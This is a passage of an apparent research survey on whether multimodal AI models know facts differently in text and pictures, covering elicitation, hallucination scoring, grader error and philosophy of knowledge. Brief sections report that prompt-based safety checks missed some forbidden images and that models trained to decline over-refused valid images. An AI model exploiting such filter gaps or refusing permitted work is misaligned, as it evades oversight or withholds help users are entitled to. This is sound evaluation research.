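When a model draws by writing code, no second AI model takes part, but the computer that runs the program handles some of the drawing. The program can repeat a shape exactly 35 times and take its letters from a font, which removes many of the rendering errors that make pictures from image models hard to interpret. If GPT-5 had written code for its map of the US and a label still read "FEORDA", bad lettering could not have been the cause. A correct map would have shown that GPT-5 could supply the names and place them, but not what the image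 generator knew.

Code-based pictures can also involve outside help. *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* (Willison, 2026) describes a poster about the kakapo, a rare parrot, that Willison asked Google's Gemini 4 Neon to make. The poster was good and all its numbers were right, but the model had found them through Google searches. It also couldn't see the finished poster, so Willison sent it pictures of places where the text didn't fit. The poster is therefore better evidence of what someone can make with these tools than of what Gemini knows about kakapos.

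Writing code also introduces new ways to fail. *ScImage* (Zhang, Eger and colleagues, 2025) compared scientific figures that older models drew directly or through code. Of 2,828 attempts in English, 308 produced no picture because the code did not compile, and these automatically scored zero. A model could have planned such a figure correctly and still scored zero because of a coding mistake.

### Drawing a picture and then reading it

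The same approach can work in the other direction, when a model fails to answer in text. The clearest example is in Knowledge Transfer Probing, where GLM-Omni could give some of the invented jersey numbers only after drawing the jersey.

Testing with real facts takes more care, especially if a second model reads the picture. If one model draws a film poster and another describes it, the second might recognise the film and add details from its own memory. To rule this out, an evaluator could use invented facts, or check that the second model cannot answer without the picture.

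Outside such cases, the benefits have been small. Liang and colleagues gave models 404 tasks that included predicting physical events, solving puzzles and comparing views of a scene. Drawing an intermediate picture raised the accuracy of Nano Banana, also called Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 40.8 to 43.6 percent, a gain of about 11 tasks. GPT-5 improved only from 42.8 to 43.4 percent. Nano Banana gained most on visual perception, from 43.7 to 50.0 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash got slightly worse at logic and maths.

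The researchers also gave pictures drawn by unified models to a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its accuracy rose by 3.5 points on physical tasks and 3.8 points on perception, but fell by 1.4 points on logic. Apparently, a picture can help or mislead a model that did not draw it, depending on how good the picture is. Small gains like these do not rule out hidden knowledge, because a model may have drawn the wrong thing or misread its own picture.

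### Scores as lower bounds

BAGEL scored 6.6, 17.8 and 62.6 percent on the same tasks with different procedures. The first score correctly measured how well it drew directly from the prompt, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that BAGEL could not solve the other 93.4 percent. A score in one modality, corrected for guessing, is a lower bound on what the model can do. A better procedure can raise that bound, but failing to find one does not prove that the model has reached its limit.

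A score is a lower bound on the capability of the whole system tested. The 33.0 percent in *GenOlympiad* is a lower bound for GPT-Image-2.5 and Sol working together, but not for GPT-Image-2.5 alone, because Sol may have supplied the answer. Similarly, BAGEL's 69.6 percent with correct prompts measures how well it draws when told what to draw, while the original task also required working that out.

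Help from a second model often still matters for risk assessment, because users can combine models too. The useful comparison is then between the combination and each model alone. On these tasks, Sol scored higher when it drew with code than when it used GPT-Image-2.5, which made the pictures look better but not more accurate overall.

### How many tries a fair comparison needs

Giving a model more ways to answer also gives it more chances to be lucky. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving any item, whether the item arrives as text or as an image. An evaluator tries every item once in each format. The results disagree if one try succeeds and the other fails, which happens with probability

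0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

At least one try succeeds unless both fail:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of solving any item on each independent try, whatever the format. If it tries each item once in each of two formats, it will succeed in only one format on 48 percent of items and in at least one on 84 percent, even though modality makes no difference. Two tries in text alone would give the same results, so the right control is an equal number of tries within one modality. The share of questions that models in REST solved in at least one of three formats needs the same control, because three independent tries at 60 percent would produce at least one success on 94 percent of questions.

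The control can also show how much modality matters. Let t be the chance of solving a particular item in text and p the chance of solving it in a picture. Take the expected disagreement between one text try and one picture try, and subtract the average disagreement between two tries in the same modality:

[t(1 − p) + p(1 − t)] − [t(1 − t) + p(1 − p)] = (t − p)²

If t and p are equal, the result is zero, however unreliable the model is. If t is 0.9 and p is 0.3, tries in different modalities disagree 66 percent of the time, and tries in the same modality disagree 30 percent of the time. The difference of 36 percentage points is the effect of modality.

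Testing a model in a second modality can reveal less than giving it another try in the first. If a model has a 0.9 chance of solving each item in text and a 0.3 chance in pictures, one try in each solves 93 percent of items on average, while two tries in text solve 99 percent. The second modality helps when the model does better in it on some items. If the chances are reversed for half of the items, one try in each modality still solves 93 percent, but two tries in text solve only 75 percent.

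The second run of GPT-Image-2.5 provides a control for the rewritten prompts. The two runs gave the same score on 702 of 801 tasks, so they differed on at most 99, or 12.4 percent. The share of tasks solved in at least one run can then be no higher than about

(14.9 + 14.2 + 12.4) / 2 = 21 percent

This is approximate, because the researchers left out pictures that their automatic grader could not assess. But a single try with Sol's prompts solved 33.0 percent, so an extra try would not explain the improvement. Luck is an even less likely explanation for BAGEL's result. If BAGEL had a 6.6 percent chance on every prompt, it would need about 15 direct tries per prompt to solve 62.6 percent of them at least once, and more if some prompts were harder than others.

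The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which several governments run jointly, recommends several trials per item in *Best Practice* (2026). It also warns that the way evaluators combine the trials affects what they measure. A common method, pass@k, counts an item as solved if any of k tries succeeds. A model with a 60 percent chance per try has a pass@5 score of 99 percent, so comparing pass@5 in text with a single try in pictures would show a large gap even if the model did equally well in both. A high pass@k score is also less useful in practice if the user can't tell which of the answers is right.

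The same guidance recommends developing prompts and settings on one set of items and reporting results on another. This matters when evaluators choose the best of several formats. If they test four formats on 50 items each, and the model's true success rate is 60 percent in all of them, the best of the four will score about 67 percent on average by luck. Testing the chosen format on new items removes this upward bias.

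### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The UK's AI Security Institute uses elicitation to avoid underestimating what models can do, but it describes current methods as inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. For example, Sol and PromptEnhancer-32B rewrote the same prompts for the same image model, but an evaluator who had tried only PromptEnhancer-32B would have concluded that rewriting made no difference.

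The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to test their models "in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", but this commitment leaves them to work out which modalities are relevant to each risk. They also agree to allow a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, partly because their tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do.

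Modality gets less attention in advice on eliciting capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's more detailed requirements. Tests should match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way people are likely to use it. The examples of elicitation include more computing time, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts, but not a change of modality. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only automated tests of language models. It suggests adjusting settings such as reasoning effort and safeguards, but not modality.

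OpenAI tested pictures separately for ChatGPT Images 2.0. It used prompts designed to produce images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and had a bioweapons expert review the results. In limited cases, the expert judged the images accurate enough that they might help. In response, OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability and wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images.

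This is a good example of testing a risk in the modality where it could occur. But OpenAI does not report how many images the expert reviewed or how the same requests turned out in text, so the test doesn't show whether the images revealed information that text answers would not have. To find out, evaluators would need matched requests and equal numbers of tries in each modality.

OpenAI's general safety tests also show the value of checking finished images. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images and collected 685 images from the standard mode that its grader judged to break the rules. Checks on the prompts would have missed 156 of these, and checks on the images would have caught 129 of those 156. A restriction that a developer trains into a model through text may not cover the images it produces.

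A low rate of harmful output doesn't necessarily mean low ability. In these tests, 22.0 percent of the standard mode's pictures broke the rules before any filtering, compared with 6.7 percent in thinking mode. OpenAI says it trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so the lower rate results from how the model handles those requests and isn't evidence that it is worse at drawing.

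### Testing whether knowledge is gone

Developers may also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, for example because it is dangerous or private. A text-only test could make the removal look more complete than it is. In UniKE, editing facts changed far more text answers than pictures, which is indirect evidence for this. If a removal method were as uneven, a model could fail every text question about a fact and still draw it correctly.

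Trying many formats can also make a model seem to know facts it doesn't. Suppose a model has completely lost some facts but still has a 5 percent chance of guessing each one on any try. After ten tries in different formats, it will have given the right answer at least once for about 40 percent of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A fair test would give the same questions, formats and number of tries to a comparable model that never learned the facts. If the two models do equally well, the successes are probably guesses.

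Prompt rewriting needs particular caution because a strong rewriter could put the missing fact into the prompt, as Sol probably did with the numbers on the dice. The picture would then be right even if the image model didn't know the fact. Evaluators can save the rewritten prompts and discard the cases where the answer appears in them. But if the model being tested wrote the prompt itself, without a search tool, an answer in the prompt shows that the model has the knowledge, unless the answer was a guess.

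## What the inconsistency means for measuring hallucination

A model that gets facts right in one modality and wrong in another has no single hallucination rate. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 100 facts, each once in text and once in a picture. The model gets 90 right in text, 60 right in pictures and 56 right in both:

| | Picture right | Picture wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Text right** | 56 | 34 |
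| **Text wrong** | 4 | 6 |

The evaluator could report any of four error rates, and each answers a different question:

| Error rate | What counts as an error | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wrong in text | How often is a written answer wrong? |
| 40% | Wrong in the picture | How often is a picture wrong? |
| 44% | Wrong in at least one | How often does a page with both contain an error? |
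| 6% | Wrong in both | How many facts did the model give in neither modality? |

The 6 percent is the closest figure to the share of facts the model lacks, but lucky guesses lower it, and the model may know some of those facts and fail to access them both times. Subtracting it from 100 percent gives the counterpart of the coverage score that van Sprang and colleagues report for REST, which is the share of questions a model solves in at least one format.

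BAGEL did similarly on GapEval's world knowledge questions, getting about 12 percent wrong in text, 42 percent in pictures and 6 percent in both.

The error rate also depends on how strict the scoring is. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave image models 1,000 exam-style drawing tasks and scored each picture in two ways. The strict score counts a picture only if all its content is right and it gets full marks for spelling, logical consistency and readability. The relaxed score gives partial credit. GPT-Image-1.5 got 43.2 percent on the strict score and 82.3 percent on the relaxed one, so its error rate on the same pictures was either 57 or 18 percent.

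The tasks have about seven scoring points each. If a model gets each point right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all seven right 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷). A short text answer may contain just one point, so comparing its error rate with a strict score for pictures, which requires every point to be right, makes the pictures look worse than they are.

### Four sources of a wrong picture

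Suppose a map of Australia should name the capital, Canberra, and the evaluator marks it wrong. There are four possible reasons:

| Source of the error | What might have happened | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is missing | The map says "Sydney", and so does the model in text | Ask in text several times, in different words |
| The fact is not accessed | The map says "Sydney", but the model says "Canberra" in text | Put the name in the drawing prompt |
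| The fact is rendered badly | The map says "Canbetra" | Ask the model to copy the word into a picture |
| The grader misreads the picture | The map says "Canberra" | Have a person look at it |

A traveller with the map would want to count the first three. Someone studying what the model has learned would count only the first, and a researcher trying to fix the model would need to know how common each is.

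### Scoring the lettering and the reasoning separately

In *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*, Hong and Zhou (2026) tried to separate bad lettering from bad reasoning. They first asked image models to copy Wikipedia passages of 64 to 512 words into a picture, and dropped the models that could not produce readable text. The remaining models then had to answer school science questions, questions about long passages and competition maths problems by writing out a full solution inside the picture.

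GPT-5.2 read the pictures and graded the final answer and each step of the solution separately. The table shows the percentages it marked correct, with GPT-5.2's own text answers for comparison.

| Model | Maths answers | Maths steps | Science answers | Science steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, in text | 93.4 | 96.9 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 72.8 | 84.5 | 96.5 | 93.1 |
| GPT-Image-1.5, medium quality | 52.0 | 61.5 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
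| GPT-Image-1.5, low quality | 1.1 | 12.6 | 98.0 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 76.1 | 41.9 | 98.1 | 31.9 |

Gemini's science pictures have an error rate of 2 percent if only the final answer counts and 68 percent if the steps count. Checking only the final answers would have missed nearly all of the false statements in these pictures.

Hong and Zhou argue that poor lettering can't explain the bad steps, because GPT-4.1 judged 99.6 percent of the characters in Gemini's maths pictures to be clearly readable. But a clear character can still be the wrong one. If Gemini meant to write a 7 and drew a clear 1, the character would pass the readability check and the grader would mark the step as bad reasoning. Even when Gemini only had to copy text, it made about one character error for every two characters in the original. Some of the steps marked as bad reasoning may therefore be rendering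 errors.

The results for GPT-Image-1.5 support this suspicion. Its maths score rose from 1.1 to 52.0 percent when the researchers changed only the quality setting, which presumably doesn't change what the model has learned. At low quality, GPT-4.1 still judged 98.3 percent of the characters readable. The low setting must have spoiled the answers in some way that a readability check doesn't detect. For example, it may have cut off text at the edge of the picture, as happened in the copying test.

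Researchers could separate rendering errors from other errors more fully by giving the image model a correct written solution and asking it to copy the solution into a picture. Any wrong step would then be a rendering error.

### Telling the model what to draw

If a prompt spells out the answer, the model doesn't need to know it. *GRADE* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to image editing. Its benchmark has 520 tasks from ten school and university subjects. One type of task is to change a drawing of a molecule to show the product of a reaction. An edit counts as correct only if it gets full marks for content, for leaving the rest of the picture as it should be, and for readability.

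The researchers rewrote the instructions for 68 tasks to state exactly what to change. Nano Banana 2's accuracy rose from 35.3 to 65.7 percent, so nearly half of its failures disappeared once it no longer had to work out the answer. Most of the remaining failures probably arose in reading the original picture, drawing the new one or grading it. The accuracy of an open model, Qwen-Edit-2511, rose only from 1.5 to 8.8 percent, or from one correct edit to six.

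Liu and colleagues also looked at the written reasoning and finished pictures of Nano Banana Pro, the best model in the test, and sorted its errors into four classes:

- **Recognition:** it misread the picture it was given.
- **Knowledge:** it did not apply a rule or convention of the subject.
- **Reasoning:** it chose the right method but made a mistake in carrying it out.
- **Generation:** it planned the right change but drew something else.

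When a model edits a picture, it can also make recognition errors, because it has to read the picture before changing it. The knowledge class includes both facts the model lacks and facts it failed to access. If Nano Banana Pro draws a reaction arrow incorrectly, its reasoning may show that it ignored the convention, but only a further question could show whether it knew the convention.

*Knowledge Visualization* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds the same comparison into a benchmark of high-school diagrams. Each diagram has a brief prompt, taken from a textbook caption, and a detailed one that describes what should appear. Most models did better with the detailed prompt, but some weaker ones, including Janus-Pro, did worse. A longer prompt is harder to follow, so a model that fails with both prompts may still know the science.

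### Unstated content in science illustrations

*Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests image models on 1,300 illustrations from scientific journals. Experts wrote a prompt for each one. The researchers then split each illustration into small items and separated the items the prompt supports from those that appear only in the illustration.

GPT Image 2 scored 0.664 out of 1 on the instructed items and 0.334 on the unstated ones. But the first score includes the layout, on which the model did very well (0.886), and the second does not. Without layout, the scores are 0.590 and 0.334:

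| | Instructed | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.809 | 0.417 |
| Labels | 0.389 | 0.141 |
| Relations between items | 0.573 | 0.443 |

Labels scored lowest even when the prompt supported them, so rendering is part of the problem. Rendering is a weaker explanation for the drop from instructed to unstated objects, because GPT Image 2 could usually draw the objects it was asked for.

Still, a score of 0.334 does not mean a hallucination rate of 67 percent. Two good illustrations of the same process can include different details, and a label has to match the published wording exactly. GPT Image 2 may have known many of the missing details but left them out because the illustration didn't need them. Most illustrations also had only two or three unstated objects, which the researchers warn can make the scores less stable.

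The same study also measures the share of a picture's content that is supported by either the prompt or the published illustration, which comes closer to measuring hallucination. GPT Image 2's labels scored 0.479, so about half of them had no support. Some of these would have been garbled or false, but others could have been correct additions, so the share of invented labels is probably lower.

### Mistakes by the grader

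A model usually grades the pictures, and it makes mistakes too. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the grader agreed with human experts about 80 percent of the time. If a grader misjudges a share m of right answers and the same share of wrong ones, a true error rate e becomes

measured error rate = m + (1 − 2m) × e

With m = 0.2, a true error rate of 10 percent becomes 26 percent, and one of 40 percent becomes 44 percent. The difference between text and pictures in the 100-fact example would therefore shrink from 30 to 18 points. GapEval's grader, which agreed with people 92 percent of the time, would shrink it only to about 25 points. Real graders may be worse at judging pictures than text, which would distort the comparison further.

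Checking an automatic grader against people helps only if the check covers what the grader will be used for. In *ImagenWorld*, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had people score pictures and mark the objects or regions that were wrong. Automatic graders were about as good as people at judging which of two pictures was better, but worse at identifying the specific errors. Such a grader could rank image models well without reliably showing why they fail.

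An automatic grader can also overestimate how readable the text in a picture is. Hong and Zhou compared the grader's readability scores with their own for 400 pictures and found eight in which a person couldn't read more than 30 percent of the characters but the grader marked about 95 percent as clear. The grader may have inferred the text from context, which would hide errors that a person would notice.

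### Right answers about images the model never saw

A model's knowledge of text can also hide a failure to see. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks, first with the images or videos and then without them, and didn't tell the models that anything was missing. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average.

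The researchers use the word "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the model never received. They found mirages in more than 60 percent of answers to 200 questions that asked about an image but came without one. When a mirage leads to the right answer, a benchmark scores it as correct even though the model invented everything it described, so a hallucination rate based only on final answers would not count the mirage.

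Guessing accounts for part of the 70 to 80 percent. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that got 80 percent right with the scans and flipped a coin without them would still keep 50/80, or 63 percent, of its accuracy. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, remove the effect of guessing by subtracting the chance level c from both accuracies:

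share kept = (accuracy without image − c) / (accuracy with image − c)

In their tests of a small Qwen model, two benchmarks had similar values before this correction, 0.83 and 0.85. Afterwards the values were 0.27 and 0.66, so the model had needed the images much more for the first benchmark than for the second.

The correction also matters for the leading models. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images with five options per question, GPT-5.1 got 61.5 percent right with the images and 43.8 percent without. It kept 71 percent of its accuracy without the images, or 57 percent when the 20 percent expected from guessing is subtracted from both scores. Gemini 3 Pro got 68.8 percent right with the images and 32.1 percent without, so it kept less than half of its accuracy, or a quarter with the correction.

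Even so, the remaining text advantage can be large. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading multimodal models and scored over 10 percent higher than radiologists on average. It could not process images, so it must have used patterns in the questions and answer options.

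To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark designers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under this instruction than when the researchers left the image out without telling it, so the usual check may miss some of these questions.

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. This cut MicroVQA by 77 percent, and GPT-5.1's score on the remaining questions fell to 15.4 percent, which is worse than guessing. The filter helps explain the low score. Three models guessing independently among five options would get 49 percent of the questions right at least once (1 − 0.8³), so the filter removes many questions that do require the image. It also keeps the questions whose wording points to a wrong option. The researchers say the cleaned scores are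 useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by using pairs of images with the same question. In one pair, the model must give the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, which is −1 in the first plot and 6 in the second. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so one that ignores the image and always gives the same answer scores zero.

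Newer results show that leading models use images when a test requires it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6 percent on 522 visual tasks and 6.6 percent when the researchers removed the images and videos.

### Saying "I am not sure" in a picture

So far, every answer has been either right or wrong, but a model can also decline to answer. Suppose 6 of the 10 text errors in the first example were "I don't know" responses. The model's error rate is still 10 percent, but it hallucinated at most 4 times.

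Training can make models decline more often. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each training question with the right image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained models to answer only when they had the right one. The models produced mirages for 45 to 88 percent of the blank and wrong images before training, and for 3 to 18 percent afterwards. Most of the remaining mirages were about wrong images of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's X-ray.

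As a side effect, the models sometimes declined to answer when the image was fine. In four training runs of one model, this happened with 3.5 to 25 percent of valid images. The mirage rate doesn't count these refusals, so a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate.

Pictures offer fewer ways than text to avoid making a claim. A writer who isn't sure whether a character on a poster is holding a sword or a wand can say so or leave out the object, but a picture has to show the character's hand either holding something or empty, and both are claims. Janus-Pro likewise has to choose all 576 picture tokens, even when the prompt gives it no good reason to prefer one over another.

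An image model could leave a label blank, draw a question mark or add a written warning, as GPT-5 did with its timeline of presidents. But current scoring rules may discourage this. In GenExam, a picture loses readability marks if an important part has no label. In the science-illustration test, a missing label lowers the coverage score but not the score for unsupported content. So the same cautious picture could look worse on one benchmark and better on another.

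A model may not express doubt even when it can. ChatGPT could have left characters it was unsure of out of its descriptions of film posters, but it added characters who weren't there. For a fair comparison, researchers would tell the model in both modalities that it may leave out anything it is unsure of, and then count right, wrong and omitted details separately.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

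If a model often gives different answers in text and in pictures, users might be able to treat a mismatch as a warning, even without knowing the right answer. At least one of two conflicting answers to a factual question must be wrong, so the average error rate across the two modalities is at least half the disagreement rate. The models that Cho and Park tested gave different answers to sounds and pictures on 54 to 70 percent of spatial questions, so their average error rates there must have been at least 27 to 35 percent.

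Whether a mismatch reveals which answer is wrong is another matter. In the example with 100 facts, this depends on the six that the model got wrong in both modalities. It may have given the same wrong answer twice or two different ones:

| | Same wrong answer for all six | Different wrong answers for all six |
|---|---|---|
| Text wrong when the two agree | 6 of 62 (10%) | 0 of 56 (0%) |
| Text wrong when they disagree | 4 of 38 (11%) | 10 of 44 (23%) |
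| Picture wrong when the two agree | 6 of 62 (10%) | 0 of 56 (0%) |
| Picture wrong when they disagree | 34 of 38 (89%) | 40 of 44 (91%) |

In both cases, a mismatch strongly suggests that the picture is wrong. It doesn't help identify wrong text answers if the wrong answers coincide, because the text is then wrong about 10 percent of the time whether or not the two agree. Comparing the two can therefore be a good way to check the picture even when it is a poor way to check the text.

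There is some evidence that wrong answers often coincide. Ye and colleagues separately trained three copies of a model with grey rectangles in place of the training images, then tested them with real images. In 40 cases, all three copies got a question wrong that the original model had got right, and in 39 of these they gave the same answer. The copies came from the same original model. A unified model's text and pictures likewise come from the same backbone, so a shared bias could cause the same error in both.

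REST provides another example, since nearly all the maths answers that DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny repeated in all three formats must have been wrong. A false claim that appears in both the captions and the pictures of the training data could also lead a model to repeat a wrong answer across formats.

A mismatch can also be due to chance, so a warning system needs repeated answers within each modality. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) applies a suitable measure to medical images shown in different colours. The measure takes the variation across all the answers and subtracts the average variation within each colour scheme. For text and pictures, it would be zero if the model gave the same mixture of two answers in both, and highest if the model always gave one answer for text and the other for pictures.

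Repeating the question in a single format is not a good substitute. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) tested uncertainty scores based on how much a model's answers vary when it gets the same input several times. It made changes to the image, to the text or across the two, and checked whether the scores rose by more than sampling noise. They did in 112 of 168 settings for image changes, but in only 10 to 14 of 40 for cross-modal changes.

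Another approach is to learn which patterns of disagreement go with errors. *UHP Detection* (2026) collects some yes-or-no judgements based on the image and others based on text. It then trains a small detector on 14 measures of how well the judgements agree within and between the two groups. This method doesn't assume that agreement always means a right answer, but it needs examples of known hallucinations to learn from.

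If a model gives the same answer with and without an X-ray, that agreement is a warning sign of a mirage, because the model may not have used the X-ray. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers as likely mirages. The label can be wrong, because a model may read the X-ray correctly and reach the same answer it would have guessed without it. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for heart scans that combined such comparisons with other checks reduced its mirage rate to zero without losing diagnostic accuracy.

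## What it takes to say that a model knows something

When a model draws a fact correctly but gets it wrong in text, whether it knows the fact depends on both the test results and what "know" means. Philosophers and psychologists have studied similar mismatches in people and animals. Their work suggests four positions, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Creating without understanding

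In *The Generative AI Paradox*, an early paper on such mismatches, West and colleagues (2023) argued that because models learn by reproducing expert work, they can become better at creating things than at understanding them. In people, they wrote, basic understanding almost always comes before the ability to produce expert work.

The researchers measured understanding in two ways. In one test, they compared how well a model picked the right answer from a list with how well it produced an answer itself. In the other, a model answered questions about model-generated content. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which friends building a house spent years sketching designs, but when asked about it, GPT-4 said they had sketched only one.

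The hypothesis is about models compared with people. If a person and a model are equally good at producing answers (g), the person should understand them better (u) by a clear margin ε:

if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was better than people at producing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a set of options. The gap depended on how obviously wrong the other options were. On one summarising task, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the others were far off the topic, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong.

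The evidence from pictures is weaker. Midjourney drew the pictures, while separate models such as CLIP and Bard had to recognize the right one or answer questions about it. A mismatch between two systems doesn't show that either one can create what it doesn't understand. West and colleagues also assumed that people would draw worse than Midjourney, without asking any to draw. The systems were less accurate at drawing what a prompt asked for than at choosing the right picture, so their drawing was stronger than their recognition only when each was compared with human performance.

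Later studies tested single networks and found mismatches in both directions. Janus-Pro drew invented faces that it couldn't describe, which fits the paradox, and Aerni and colleagues suggest that the earlier results may be a symptom of modal aphasia. But BAGEL got far more of GapEval's world knowledge questions right in text than in pictures. Niu and colleagues taught models about invented characters, and the models could state facts that they usually failed to draw.

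Whether learning to draw helps a model understand seems to depend on the task, the amount of training data for understanding, and the design of the network. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) summarizes controlled studies as showing that training in understanding helps drawing, but that whether training in drawing helps understanding depends on the task. In one study that Qiu and colleagues cite, the benefit of drawing practice shrank from 5.0 points to 0.4 as the number of training examples for understanding rose from one million to seven million. According to *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, training on both tasks together improved understanding and harmed drawing when the tasks shared all the weights, but harmed understanding and improved drawing when the weights were partly separate.

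The paradox therefore describes some cases well, such as the film posters, but it isn't a general rule about these models.

### Comparisons with people

Aerni and colleagues compare modal aphasia to two findings about people. Patients with optic aphasia can see and identify an object but can't name it when they see it. In verbal overshadowing, describing something from visual memory makes a person worse at recognizing it later.

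Optic aphasia is a problem with naming an object in view, whereas ChatGPT failed to describe posters that were not in view. SenseNova is a closer match, because it could show in a brightness map which point in a photograph was nearer but usually chose the wrong letter when it answered in text. Aphasia is also usually the loss of an ability, but Janus-Pro was never able to describe the invented faces.

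If models had something like verbal overshadowing, describing a thing first would make their drawings of it worse. BAGEL's results are mixed. It drew the invented characters' favourite fruits and flowers much better after reasoning in text, but in another test it did worse when its own reasoning stayed in its context. The poster study can't show whether describing a poster first affects the drawing, because ChatGPT drew and described each poster in separate conversations.

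These comparisons also assume a single learner. A patient who can't name a hammer but shows how to use it must have the knowledge somewhere, because one brain learned about hammers and now controls both hand and speech. A chatbot may consist of two models with different training. If so, ChatGPT's posters and descriptions come from separate models, only one of which learned the subject well.

Even a single network may have learned less evenly across modalities than a person. Aerni and colleagues point out that a website is more likely to follow a film's title with the poster than with a description of it. A person who had seen the poster that often would probably have talked about it too, and could check a description by sketching the poster and looking at the sketch. A model can check a description this way only if its design and the test allow it.

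### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish what someone knows (competence) from what they do on a particular occasion (performance). A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the right form. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that researchers should make the same distinction when they study machines.

His examples show how changing the form of the answer can reveal knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers measured how long babies looked at things, the babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, but he still never learned to sign grammatically. That made it more likely that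 he lacked the ability to learn grammar.

GPT-5's misspelt book spines fit this position well, because the bad lettering is a problem of execution, like a baby's clumsy hands. The film posters fit less well, since ChatGPT normally has no trouble writing.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, offer a way to decide such cases. They call a demand of a test auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability the test is meant to measure. Their example is a test of whether a language model is sensitive to grammar. Asking the model which of two sentences is better also requires it to make explicit judgements. Comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences avoids this demand and often gives better results.

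By this standard, lettering is auxiliary to knowing the name of a state. Describing a poster in words is auxiliary to knowing what is on it if the test is meant to find out what the model stored during training, but not if it is meant to find out whether the model can tell people what the poster shows.

Millière and Rathkopf give two other reasons why a competent model might fail. It might do too little computation before answering, or another process in the network might interfere. The first could explain why BAGEL drew the answers to simple sums much better after reasoning in text. But Millière and Rathkopf also warn that performance can exceed competence, as when a student cheats. A model that draws a perfect poster may be able to reproduce that one image without being able to use any of its details in another way.

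A failure is better evidence of missing competence when the test leaves few other explanations. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that only had to label two shapes as the same or different, and did little better than guessing. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still failed after a million. The equivalent for a fact would be a model that fails repeatedly in every modality, even when it can pick the answer from a list. Even then, the model's scores are only lower bounds on what it knows.

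### Information for one purpose and not another

In *Fragmentation and information access*, the philosophers Elga and Rayo (2019) describe what someone knows without first deciding which failures are superficial. They compare memory to a phone book, where you can quickly find a number from a name but not a name from a number. A phone book sorted by number contains the same information, but lets you quickly find the name instead.

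In one of their examples, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she lives in 23-H, but if they ask who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say that Jack believes she lives there, we would wrongly expect him to be able to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we would wrongly expect him to be able to answer neither.

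Elga and Rayo therefore use an access table, which lists the information a person can use immediately under each condition. Such a table suits BAGEL after it learned to draw new objects from their names. BAGEL could use the link between name and object to draw the object and, to some extent, to match a picture with a name from a list, but not to produce the name itself.

If the table had a row for every font and image size, it would be only a list of test results. Elga and Rayo want enough rows to account for most of a person's behaviour, but few enough to show a pattern. In Knowledge Transfer Probing, SenseNova-U1 got most of the jersey numbers right when drawing and none when answering in text, which is a good reason to give drawing and text separate rows. One map and one list from GPT-5 are not enough to justify separate rows.

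Access tables don't explain what causes a difference, so they can describe a chatbot made of two models as easily as a single network. This is useful when nobody outside the company knows the design. But access tables also include false information, so someone who took GPT-5's map at face value would record that, for the purpose of drawing, Florida is called "FEORDA". Before recording that, they would need other evidence to rule out a rendering error.

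The table also doesn't settle whether someone knows a fact that appears in only one row. The philosopher David Lewis tentatively suggested that a person knows something if any one compartment of their mind knows it. Elga and Rayo reject the equivalent rule for belief. They think someone has a belief when that person shows enough of the behaviour that others would expect from a believer.

### Using the fact consistently

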